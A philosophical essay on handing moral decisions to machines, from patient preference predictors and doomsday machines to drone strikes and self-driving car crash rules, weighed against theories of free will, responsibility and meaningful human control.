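Most people never write an advance directive, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) reports that existing directives often don't cover the decision at hand. Relatives or friends then have to decide, often under great strain. They misstate the patient's wishes in about a third of cases, according to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents for advance care planning.

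The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed software that would use data about large numbers of people to predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. Suppose that 75 out of 100 patients like Margo would refuse a ventilator. A program that recommended refusal for all of them would be right 75 times, while relatives would be right about 67 times. But the program would be wrong about all 25 patients who wanted the ventilator, because their wishes differed from those of most similar patients.

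Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose to solve this with a language model trained further on material about the individual patient. Their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), describes such a model as something like a "digital psychological twin". Nobody had built one when they wrote the reply.

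Several objections concern autonomy. O'Neil argues that a prediction should rest on information the patient would accept as relevant to her preferences. A woman might reasonably object if her age and postcode decided whether she lived. Earp and colleagues answer that their version better meets this objection because it would draw on information specific to her. John and Sharadin object that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a preference. This resembles the claim that machines can't act for the right reasons, but it matters less if substituted judgment only requires getting the patient's answer right. A brother who correctly reports that his sister would refuse surgery has given the doctors what they need, even if he doesn't understand why.

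The most damaging objection applies even to a perfect predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) argues that a prediction reconstructed from patterns in data differs in kind from a preference that the patient has thought about and authorised for later use. Dworkin made the same point about human surrogates forty years earlier. He held that others can respect a person's past decision only if she actually made one, with similar circumstances in mind. A guess about what would fit her character may help show what is good for her, but acting on it means that other people decide how her life ends.

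Binding oneself in advance does seem to be a use of freedom, so precommitment can't justify using a predictor on someone who never agreed to it. If Ulysses had fallen asleep before reaching the Sirens, and his crew had tied him up because they thought he would have wanted it, he would not have bound himself, however good their guess was. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* replies that such concerns don't show that nobody should develop the software. That is right, because a patient could authorise its use in advance, much as she might name her brother as her surrogate. She would then be choosing a procedure, and to make an informed choice she would need to know how often it was wrong about people like her.

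She would also need to know whether it responded to what she cared about. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a way to test general language models for this. The researchers gave four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, medical cases in which the patient either stated no preference or expressed one of twelve, such as putting quality of life before length of life. Each model had to recommend a treatment, score its aggressiveness from 1 to 5, and report separately whether it had acknowledged the patient's values and whether they had influenced the recommendation. The distinction matters because a model can acknowledge a patient's wishes and still recommend what it would have recommended without them. A predictor has a harder task because it must first infer the wishes.

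Relatives might not let the software decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported using software to predict a patient's preferences, but a common view was that surrogates, rather than those preferences, should determine the treatment. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. Doctors might not let the software decide either. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* reports research done in a country where the law does not oblige doctors to follow either a care plan or a surrogate when deciding on resuscitation, so a doctor there could overrule even very accurate software.

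### The doomsday machine

Nuclear strategists have considered a far more drastic form of precommitment. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined a device that could destroy all human life, buried deep underground and connected to a computer. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States, it would set off the device. Kahn used the example to show what a perfectly credible threat would involve, and did not recommend building the device.

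The doomsday machine's threat would be credible because retaliation would be automatic and nobody could withdraw it. Without the machine, a president whose country lay in ruins might see no point in killing millions of people on the other side, and an enemy who expected that might risk an attack. Elster (2000) notes in *Preface and Acknowledgments* that people sometimes precommit themselves to anger to get their way, and the doomsday machine would be a similar precommitment that doesn't depend on anger.

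A threat of retaliation might be worth making because it can reduce expected harm. Let H be the harm of a surprise attack, and suppose retaliation would add the same amount again. If the chance of an attack is p without the threat and q with it, expected harm is pH without the threat and 2qH with it. The threat therefore reduces expected harm whenever it more than halves the chance of an attack. If it cuts the chance from 10% to 1%, expected harm falls from 0.1H to 0.02H. But once an attack has happened, retaliating adds another H of harm without preventing any.

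In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) drew three paradoxes from situations like this. He imagines a nation that can probably prevent a terrible attack only by really intending to retaliate against innocent people, because its enemy would see through a bluff. The intention would very likely work, and the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. Yet if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

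The first paradox is that it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. Usually, intending a wrong act is also wrong. A man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes. But an intention to retaliate changes what the enemy does, and if that prevents an attack, nobody ever retaliates.

The second paradox is that a rational and good leader can't form the intention to retaliate. She knows that when the time came she would have conclusive reasons not to, and she can't sincerely plan to ignore them. Kavka calls such a person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". The third paradox, which follows from the other two, is that it could be right for her to corrupt herself, perhaps through a programme of re-education, until she became vengeful enough to mean the threat.

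Kavka mentions that strategists had considered handing control of retaliation to vengeful people or to machines programmed to retaliate, and he adds the leader's own corrupted future self as a third possibility. Using a machine seems to let the leader keep her conscience. She doesn't have to become someone who would kill millions for revenge, because nobody will have to decide to do it.

She keeps less of it than this suggests, though. A leader who had corrupted herself might still recover her scruples in the last ten minutes, and the machine would remove even that chance. If it fired, the deaths would not be an accident, and her decision to switch it on would be the only decision behind them. Kavka's argument may still show that she was right to take the risk, but she could not say that the machine chose to kill.

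Others deny that it can be right to make a threat but wrong to carry it out. Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, argues that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. David Gauthier reasons similarly about rationality. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, summarises his argument that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it, even when the act itself does no good. These arguments remove the paradox, but they would permit killing millions of people for the sake of a policy that had already failed. David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains* (1984) keeps the paradox, in which it may be good to form an intention that it would be evil to fulfil.

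Automatic retaliation also carries the risk of firing by mistake, which none of these arguments removes. With the same invented numbers, suppose the machine has a 4% chance of doing so and the enemy then fires back. The expected harm rises by 0.08H, which cancels the whole benefit of the threat. A doomsday machine has no person to catch a false alarm, as the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles.

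The Soviet Union came closest to building a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), its planners considered a fully automatic system but settled on Perimeter, which left the final launch order to a few officers in a bunker. The officers could give that order if the leadership had given permission beforehand, contact with the leadership had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions.

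Several nuclear states have since promised to keep people in control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either joint statement. These promises rule out Kahn's machine, but they would allow software to report an attack to a president who has only a few minutes to decide how to respond.

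### Sparing people the choice

Ulysses binds himself because he expects to choose badly. People might also hand over a choice because there is no good way to make it and making it would haunt them. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that machines could relieve people of some of these decisions.

Danaher calls a choice tragic when two moral obligations conflict and, whichever one a person meets, the other still has a claim on her. His main example is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. He takes from Bernard Williams the idea that such conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. If I learn that my wedding was on a Saturday, I stop believing it was on a Friday. But if I spend the summer in Aruba, I may go on wishing I had gone to New York. Similarly, the doctor who saves the younger patient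 still feels that she owed something to the older one.

People can pretend that such choices aren't tragic, accept responsibility and live with the guilt, or delegate the choice. Danaher thinks each option has drawbacks. Delegating to other people moves the burden onto them, as Facebook did when it hired moderators to look at traumatic material so that its users wouldn't have to. Machines, as far as anyone knows, don't feel distress. But delegating to them fully relieves people only if they accept a responsibility gap and don't look for somebody to blame.

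Like a machine, a coin would feel no distress. If three sailors are on a raft that can carry only two, they can draw lots without anyone having to judge whose life is worth more. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes best, but he wants machines for cases where the claims aren't equal and somebody has to weigh them, such as dividing a budget among hospitals.

The obvious objection is that people who delegate a choice are evading responsibility for it. Ezio Di Nucci argues that managers who let a machine allocate a hospital's resources are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated them themselves, because they chose to settle the matter that way. Danaher answers that delegating can be blameless even when making the choice oneself would leave a moral taint. Two farmers who can't agree how to divide a field may be wise to ask an arbitrator, and asking doesn't make the ruling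 their own. He adds that people shouldn't bear much blame for tragic choices anyway, so little is lost when a machine takes them over.

Rubel and colleagues describe a more cynical kind of evasion, which they call agency laundering. When Facebook's software helped advertisers target antisemites, the company cited the complexity of its algorithms, although it controlled them and profited from the advertisements. Danaher accepts that companies could misuse his argument by calling a profitable choice tragic. He would require open discussion before anyone delegated a decision to a machine, and suggests insurance funds to compensate people it harmed.

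These safeguards fit badly with another part of Danaher's case. Writing a moral choice into software can force people to state the trade-off they are making, which would increase their sense of responsibility for it. He says that to avoid this, we might sometimes prefer a system that doesn't show how it weighs competing claims. But people who don't know how a machine weighs lives can't make an informed choice to be bound by it, and they can hardly hold an open discussion about whether to use it. He also says that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system takes the competing claims seriously. It is hard to see where that confidence would come from if they had deliberately chosen not to know how the system weighs those claims.

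### The people who never agreed

A doctor can bind herself to accept a machine's choice between two patients, but that doesn't bind the patients. She is better off because she doesn't have to choose. The patient who is turned away doesn't benefit, and he may never have agreed to let a machine decide. In contrast, Danaher's farmers both went to the arbitrator, and all three sailors could agree to draw lots, so everyone who might lose had bound himself to the outcome.

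Elster came to doubt his own use of the Ulysses story for a similar reason. He had treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, until the historian Jens Arup Seip objected, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He pointed out that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

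The two crash rules differ in the same way. When the passenger tells her car to hit the barrier and spare pedestrians, the extra risk falls on her, and she has accepted it. If she had told it to protect her no matter what, she would have acted just as freely, but the risk would fall on people who had never heard of her rule. The officer's drone is even less like Ulysses's case, since the officer gives up the power to hold fire and the truck driver dies. The doomsday machine is the extreme case, in which the builders bind themselves to kill people in another country who have threatened nobody, many of them children.

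A defender could reply that people often harm others without their consent and without doing wrong. Pedestrians don't agree to each car that passes, and human doctors also turn patients away. A society might also adopt one crash rule for every car by a fair vote, knowing that nearly everyone is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian. That would be better than letting passengers choose the rule for themselves. But it would be justified by the fairness of the vote and the number of lives saved, and people who voted against the rule would still not have bound themselves.

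## What theories of free will say about a delegated decision

The passenger who tells her car to spare pedestrians gives up a later choice on purpose, and the officer who launches the drone can't hold fire once it is on its way. Whether either has lost free will depends on what free will is. Philosophers disagree about that, and some of their theories give much more support than others to the claim that delegating a decision takes away free will.

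### When a person must be able to do otherwise

Many philosophers have accepted that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes this as the thought behind excuses like "I had no choice". The principle doesn't specify when people must have had the ability to do otherwise. If they must have it at the point of action, the passenger and the officer both lack it, because she can't change the car's course and he can't recall the drone. Nobody else can either, so nobody would be responsible for the deaths, and delegation would remove free will in both cases.

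That version of the principle is too strict even for people who delegate nothing. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) imagines an ambulance driver who is sent to 778 Dowling Street. He repeats the address correctly but drives to 78 Downing Street, and the patient dies. He had taken methamphetamine, knowing what it did to his mind, and a doctor testifies that he couldn't have remembered an unfamiliar address for more than two minutes. So he almost certainly couldn't have driven to the right place, but few people would excuse him.

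Van Inwagen concludes that a person is at fault for a harm only if they were able to do otherwise at some point, possibly long before the harm. He argues that if a death is somebody's fault, that person should have done something differently, and that "you should do this" is the right advice only for someone who is able to do it.

Suppose the officer launches the drone at noon and it strikes at three. It would be pointless to advise him at three to hold fire, but it made sense at noon to advise him to wait until the market traffic had cleared. If he should have waited, the death of a farmer at three is his fault, and he had all the freedom he needed to be at fault. The same goes for the passenger, who could have set a different rule the night before. If the manufacturer set the rule, then the manufacturer could have chosen a different one and the passenger never could.

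The case is harder if the officer was right to launch the drone at noon. At three, it finds a broken-down truck, with the unarmed driver sitting on the bumper eating his lunch. A soldier at the roadside could have let him live, and perhaps should have. With the drone, nobody was ever able to spare him while also knowing of a reason to. So no one is at fault, although no one lacked free will. Delegating the decision removed the situation in which someone could have treated him rightly or wrongly.

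### The car that would have braked anyway

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and will make him do it if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

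Automatic emergency braking is close to a device of this kind. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the car will brake if the driver hasn't done so within a second. She brakes after half a second, so the automatic system never engages. The car would have stopped even if she hadn't braked, but she deserves as much credit as a driver whose car has no such system.

Defenders of the principle reply that some alternative always remains. The lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explain that Black's device needs a warning sign, such as a moment's hesitation, and that Jones could have produced or withheld that sign. Philosophers call this a flicker of freedom. In Jones's case it may be too slight to matter, but the driver has much more than a flicker, because she could have kept her foot off the brake and let the car brake. To rule that out, the car would have to control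 her decision as well as the brakes. So emergency braking is a poor counterexample to the principle, though it shows that a machine can guarantee an outcome without taking anything away from the person who brings it about.

This is less comforting for people who delegate than it sounds, because the example works only if the machine stays idle. A delegated decision is more like the car braking while the driver reads a message. The child is just as safe, but the driver deserves no credit. Still, if Frankfurt is right, Leveringhaus can't base his argument on the fact that nobody could have stopped the drone. He would have to show that the strike didn't come from a person's choice in the way that matters.

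Van Inwagen isn't persuaded by Frankfurt. He imagines Henry, who has promised to feed a friend's cat but goes to Camp David to join the President, leaving the cat to starve. Unknown to Henry, a neurosurgeon would have made him change his mind if he had decided to stay. Van Inwagen thinks "stay and feed the cat" was never the right advice, since Henry couldn't have followed it.

Their disagreement would matter if a weapon served as a backstop. Suppose an officer is aiming at a truck driver, and a drone overhead will kill the driver if the officer hasn't fired within a minute. Somebody else launched the drone, and the officer can't call it off. He fires after ten seconds. On Frankfurt's view, he is responsible for the death. *When the Will Is Free* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1992) quotes an earlier principle of van Inwagen's, that we can't blame people for a state of affairs unless they could at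 some time have prevented it. By that principle, the officer may be to blame for shooting, but not for the fact that the driver was dead a minute later. Most people would probably side with Frankfurt, since the officer's bullet killed the driver.

### Acting on desires one endorses

If free will is sourcehood, meaning that a person is the source of her actions, a delegated act is more likely to be free, because people can be the source of events they no longer control. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt explained free will in terms of desires about desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. On this account, a person has free will when the desire that moves her to act is the one she wants to be moved by.

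The passenger wants to live, but she doesn't want that desire to decide whom the car hits. If she were driving, fear might overpower her as the craving overpowers the addict. By setting the rule in advance, she ensures that the desire she endorses takes effect. On Frankfurt's theory, delegating a decision can therefore sometimes make a person's will freer than keeping it would.

Setting the rule expresses her will, however, while the turn into the barrier does not, because no desire of hers is causing it at the time. This hardly matters while she still endorses the rule. But once she has her sister's baby in the car and wants to protect it, she is like the addict, because something is now carrying her along against the will she wants to have. A passenger who tapped "accept" without reading has no view about the rule, so the crash neither expresses her will nor goes against it.

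A drone strike reflects the officer's will only as far as the target profile does. He may want to cut off the enemy's fuel and also want never to be a man who kills someone harmless for no purpose. Engineers can turn the first desire into a description of a truck, but the second would have become apparent only when he saw the driver eating lunch. Whether a strike reflects his will therefore varies, and most strikes may be just what he would have wanted even though this one isn't.

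Someone else can also cause a person to endorse a desire. Kane (2009), in *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, mentions the novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens can do whatever they want because others have conditioned them to want only what they can have. If a carmaker could condition its customers as thoroughly to favour a rule that protects a car's occupants, those customers would pass Frankfurt's test. Kane would say they still lacked free will, because the origin of their desires matters to him.

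### Guidance control

In 1998 Fischer and Ravizza published a theory on which people can be responsible for an act even if they couldn't have done otherwise. It requires them to have *guidance control*, which *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) breaks down into two requirements. First, the process by which a person decides must respond to reasons. This means that a person using that process would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a wide enough range of situations. A man with agoraphobia may fail this requirement because he sees that someone in the street needs his help but is still unable to go outside.

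The process must also be the person's own, which requires her to believe, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly relied on chance, so she can't blame the coin for the result.

Guidance control depends on how a decision actually came about. A driver who brakes before her car does it for her has guidance control, because she would not have braked for a plastic bag blowing across the road. It makes no difference that the car would have stopped anyway.

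Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating a machine as part of the process through which people decide. The theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. They chose a compatibilist theory partly because libertarians, who think free will requires that causes leave the choice open, credit humans with a special power that machines lack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that libertarians must therefore think any delegation removes responsibility. That doesn't follow, because libertarians such as van Inwagen and Kane allow people to be responsible for something they can no longer avoid, as long as they made the right sort of free choice earlier.

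### Tracking and tracing

The governments that demand "meaningful human control" have never agreed on precisely what it means. To define it precisely, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn guidance control into two conditions on machines, which they call *tracking* and *tracing*.

A machine meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A system that checks for children near a target tracks their presence only if it would report children if they were there and wouldn't if they weren't. A system can give correct answers without meeting this standard. Researchers once trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, and it did well on new photographs, but it had learned to look for snow, which appeared behind most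 of the wolves, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

The officer's drone has the same weakness. Suppose it destroys fifty trucks in a month, all belonging to the enemy. The officer wanted them attacked because they carried ammunition, but the drone responded only to their shape and heat. If a charity had carried flour in the same model of truck, the drone would have attacked that truck too. It therefore fails the tracking condition on an open road, despite its perfect record.

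The same drone might meet the condition on a road that only the enemy's army can reach, because shape and heat would then be a reliable guide to what the officer cares about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this way of meeting it, and suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could stay under control if it had its own lane. So whether a machine tracks human reasons depends partly on where people use it. Even on the closed road, though, the drone wouldn't respond to the sight of a man eating his lunch. That counts as a failure only if pity is one of the relevant reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant.

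The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what the machine can do and what effects it may have, and also that people may rightly hold him or her to account for those effects. The same person must be able to understand both. Suppose the engineers know that the drone can't tell a flour truck from an ammunition truck, but they assume that choosing a safe area is the officer's job. The officer accepts that it is his job, but he had a day's training and thinks the drone can read markings. Although everyone has acted in good faith, the drone is outside meaningful human control because nobody understands both its limits and their own responsibility for its effects.

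This could easily happen, because the condition demands a lot of an officer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous weapon. The list includes its accuracy, whether it can obey the laws of war in that place, whether the staff could switch it off in time, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. Better training and a plainer manual could therefore bring the drone under control without changing the drone itself.

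If the drone meets both conditions, then on this theory its strikes belong to people much as their own acts do, and delegation does not remove free will. If it fails either condition, nobody has the control that responsibility requires. But meeting the conditions doesn't make a strike right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to kill civilians meets both, which is why we can blame him.

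The conditions also don't specify who must have control. The machine may respond to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers but not to those of the person using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules and not an individual driver's reading of them. A car could then be under meaningful human control even if the woman inside it had no control. The conditions don't require the same person to satisfy both, either. The drone might respond to the reasons of a minister who approved its rules years ago, while the only person who understands it is an officer who thinks those rules are wrong. Fischer and Ravizza were describing a single person who decides and answers for the decision, and there is no such person in the drone case.

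### The trouble with tracing back

The tracing condition takes its name from an older idea. A drunk driver who hits someone may have been unable to control the car, but we trace her responsibility back to when she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive home. Van Inwagen's ambulance driver is a similar case. Defenders of the design stage also rely on tracing for much of their argument.

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice often fails. People are normally responsible only for what they could have known about, and they may have made the earlier choice too long ago to foresee where it would lead. In one of his examples, Jeff the Jerk is a middle-aged manager who lays off employees with casual cruelty. He became this way by setting out, at fifteen, to copy boys whose rudeness made them popular. He seems blameworthy for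 how he treats his employees, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas suggests that we can give up tracing, change our view of what responsible people need to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *Truth About Tracing* that we need to trace the right description of the later conduct. The boy couldn't have foreseen the layoffs, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, grants that this reply may work for Vargas's own examples but doesn't think it removes the difficulty. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, tries to reduce the difficulty by examining more closely what a person has to know to be responsible.

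Fischer and Tognazzini's reply suits machines unusually well, because designers already think in general descriptions. An engineer can't foresee that a car will hit a particular cyclist, but she can foresee that it will sometimes hit cyclists in the rain, and she may have an estimate of how often. The boy of fifteen had nothing comparable to go on. The drawback is that the engineer, like the council that raises a speed limit, is responsible only for the general outcome that some cyclists are hit.

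We may be able to do without tracing. Matt King argues that recklessness and negligence can fully explain why we blame people in such cases, and Flummer (2016) replies to him in *In Defense of Tracing*. King's view fits Leveringhaus's charge that deploying such weapons is often reckless. The officer's fault would be complete when he pressed the button, and we wouldn't need a theory of how his responsibility extends to three o'clock. King's view fits less well when everyone took reasonable care and a trained system still did something no one had thought of. In such cases, Vargas's third option, that people are responsible for less than we would like, may be true.

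### Choices that tear people in two

Under the theories discussed so far, people who delegate a decision usually keep their free will and use it earlier, when they choose to delegate. The claim that delegation takes away free will is more plausible if free choices are rare, because a machine might then take over a large share of them.

Van Inwagen argued in 1989 that people rarely have a choice about what they do. His argument, which Fischer and Ravizza set out in detail, uses the rule that if someone now has no choice about the fact that *p*, and no choice about the fact that if *p* then *q*, then he now has no choice about the fact that *q*. A soldier who regards shooting a prisoner as indefensible, and has no wish to do it, can't change at this moment what he regards as indefensible. Van Inwagen thinks the soldier also has no choice about the fact that someone with that attitude won't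 shoot. It follows that he has no choice about not shooting.

The same reasoning covers anything a person strongly wants to do and has no desire to avoid, such as answering a phone call he has been longing for. It also covers anything that seems the obvious thing to do. These cases make up most of life. The exceptions are choices between equally attractive things, between duty and inclination, and between values that can't be measured on a common scale. Speaks (2009), in *The scope of free will*, notes that van Inwagen seems to doubt that people have a real choice even between interchangeable things. If so, people choose freely only when they are torn about something that matters to them.

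Kane reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks we are ultimately responsible for an act only if we are at least partly responsible for the character and motives that produced it. This requirement would regress forever unless some of our choices formed our character without our existing character having settled them. He calls these choices *self-forming actions*. His example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She wants to call for help and she wants to get to her meeting, and nothing settles which she will do until she chooses. Whichever she does, she does it on purpose and for a reason she accepts as her own. Her choice also shapes her character, making her a little more the kind of person who stops to help or the kind who walks on.

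Orwell's choice at the trench looks like one of these, since he was torn between his cause and his pity for the man. If a drone had been watching the trench instead, Orwell would have lost one of the few choices that, on this view, make people who they are. A doctor who must choose between a patient of 50 and one of 80 is in the same position. Danaher recommends machines for tragic choices because people are torn over them, but Kane and van Inwagen hold that being torn is what makes such choices free.

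How much free choice a person gives up by delegating depends on which decisions count as free. Suppose a doctor makes 100,000 decisions in her career and hands 30 agonising ones to a machine. If all her decisions were free, she has given up 0.03% of her free choices. If only the decisions she was torn over were free, and there were 60 of those, including the 30 she handed over, she has given up half.

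The example of a self-driving car does little to support this argument when the brakes fail too late for a human to react, because nobody can be torn between options in three tenths of a second. A driver could be torn, however, with twenty seconds to decide on a long descent.

A machine couldn't replace what the doctor gives up even if its behaviour were undetermined too. Kane explains why in *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem* with the example of an assassin who aims at a prime minister but hits an aide because of a random twitch in his arm. The assassin might have done otherwise, but only by accident. Similarly, if random noise in the drone's sensors makes it miss a truck, the driver survives, but no one chose to spare him.

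Delegating can also be a self-forming action. In the same essay, Kane discusses Martin Luther's words on breaking with Rome, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Kane grants that Luther might have acted of his own free will even if he couldn't have done otherwise at that moment, provided that his earlier struggles had made him that kind of man. A passenger who agonized over whether her life should count for more than a stranger's, and then set the rule, can say something similar as the car turns into the barrier. But an officer who routinely launches drones isn't torn about it, and by van Inwagen's reasoning he may have no choice about launching. An engineer who picks the obviously sensible setting may have had no choice about that either. In such a case, it's possible that nobody made a free choice at any point between the design of the machine and the death. To find one, we might have to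 look much further back, at how these people came to find their choices so obvious.

This is the closest any of the theories comes to making the claim literally true, but it depends on a view that few philosophers share. It also doesn't require machines, because on that view a driver who brakes without thinking has no choice about braking either.

Fischer and Ravizza give two good reasons to resist van Inwagen's argument. The man waiting for his phone call could worry about whether he is free and let the phone ring five times to prove it. As long as he can form such a wish and act on it, he has a choice, even if he never uses it. They also imagine Betty, who grew up mildly patriotic in a small town and has never thought much about it. When a foreign agent asks her to sell secrets, she refuses at once. She was never torn about refusing or about becoming patriotic, but it would be strange to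 deny that she is responsible for refusing. *Are We Rarely Free?* (2002) also finds the arguments that we are rarely free unconvincing. Kane's weaker point survives these objections. Even if people are free when they answer the phone, they may form their characters mostly through hard choices, which are the ones they are most tempted to hand over.

### If nobody has free will

Some philosophers deny that anyone has free will. Derk Pereboom argues that nobody has the kind of control that would make people deserve blame or praise, because what we do ultimately comes from factors beyond our control. If he is right, handing a decision to a machine can't take away free will, because nobody had it in the first place. It also doesn't create a new responsibility gap, because nobody deserves blame when a soldier fires either.

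A sceptic about free will could share most of the practical worries about the drone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set sceptics aside too quickly, on the ground that sceptics see no relevant difference between human actions and natural events. Pereboom, a sceptic, can agree that a soldier weighs reasons and that a falling rock doesn't. He also thinks we can hold wrongdoers to account in order to protect people and to help the wrongdoers improve. For those purposes, it matters whether somebody can still be talked out of a strike at three o'clock, and whether anyone will learn from it afterwards. A sceptic could also object that a machine imposes other people's values on the passenger, because that objection doesn't depend on whether anyone deserves blame.

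### Losing an occasion and losing a capacity

In his textbook *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) compares someone making a decision to a traveller at a fork in a road. To have free will is to be able, at least sometimes, to take more than one of the forks. A traveller whose road has no fork today hasn't lost this power, and neither has the officer. Fischer and Ravizza make the related point that people can have an ability they never exercise. For example, someone who never eats to excess isn't a glutton but still has the ability to become one.

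A single delegated decision takes away at most one occasion to exercise free will. Losing many such occasions might matter in three ways, only one of which involves people getting worse at choosing. Finding out whether that happens requires evidence about skills and habits.

By van Inwagen's definition, a person would also lose free will if machines took over every decision in which she had more than one real option, even if her mind stayed sharp, because the definition requires her to have such a choice "at least sometimes." No one is near that point. The closest case would be a person for whom machines made all the hard choices, assuming van Inwagen is right about how rare free choices are.

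Kane's theory suggests the remaining way delegation could reduce free will. If people form their characters through choices they feel torn over, someone who has faced fewer of them has done less to shape who she is, even if she would choose well when faced with one. Age would then matter, because a surgeon of sixty who lets a machine decide which patient gets the last bed has already formed her character through decades of such decisions, while a conscript of nineteen who watches a drone do the killing has hardly begun to form one.

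## Whose values the machine carries out

An employer may put a worker in a self-driving car that always protects its occupant, a rule she finds repugnant. On nearly every theory of free will, she still has hers. If this wrongs her, she has lost some personal autonomy, and how much depends on who chose the rule and whether she had a say in it.

### The child at the tunnel

The philosopher Jason Millar made this complaint in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). He imagines a self-driving car with one passenger on a single-lane mountain road, approaching a narrow tunnel. A child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger. Millar thinks there is no right answer, and that people have argued too much about what the car should do and too little about who should decide.

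Most people assume that the car's designers should decide. Millar disagrees because, for the passenger, this is an end-of-life decision, and doctors don't make those for their patients. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether anyone should try to restart her heart. A doctor who overrode them would be acting paternalistically, even with good medical reasons. Millar calls it "paternalism by design" when engineers decide for the passenger. A very old woman might always choose to hit the wall, while most other people might never choose it. He considers both choices reasonable, and thinks people keep their autonomy by making the choice themselves.

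He doesn't want cars to consult their passengers about everything. Doctors need explicit consent only for sufficiently serious matters, and he thinks designers should apply a similar test. He also accepts limits on what passengers may choose. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics notes that he would not allow a setting that swerved only to avoid males.

The medical comparison supports only half of what Millar wants. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, and so does a passenger who chooses the wall. But a passenger who chooses to hit the child decides that somebody else will die, and no hospital lets a patient do that, however personal the matter is to her. No hospital makes a patient die to save a stranger either. Medical ethics therefore suggests that the passenger may volunteer for the wall but that nobody may force her into it. It leaves open how designers should program the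 car for a passenger who hasn't volunteered.

How much autonomy is at stake is also debatable. Bus passengers have no say in how the driver will react to a child in the road, and nobody calls this paternalism. But the driver has probably never thought about it, whereas the car's designers may have decided years ahead and could have asked the passengers.

### A knob for the value of one's own life

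*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a control that would let the designers of a self-driving car ask the passenger whose lives it should put first. In its simplest form, the control has three settings. The altruistic setting always sacrifices the passenger to save other people, the egoistic setting does the reverse, and the impartial setting counts every life equally and minimises deaths.

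Their main reason is legal. If a driver didn't create the danger and stays on course to save her own life, killing pedestrians, she can often plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law to escape a present danger. A programmer is in no danger, so a court might reject that defence from him, especially if his program killed several people to save one. The knob gives the choice back to someone whose own life is at risk, so Contissa and colleagues think the defence could apply again, though that person might still have to pay compensation.

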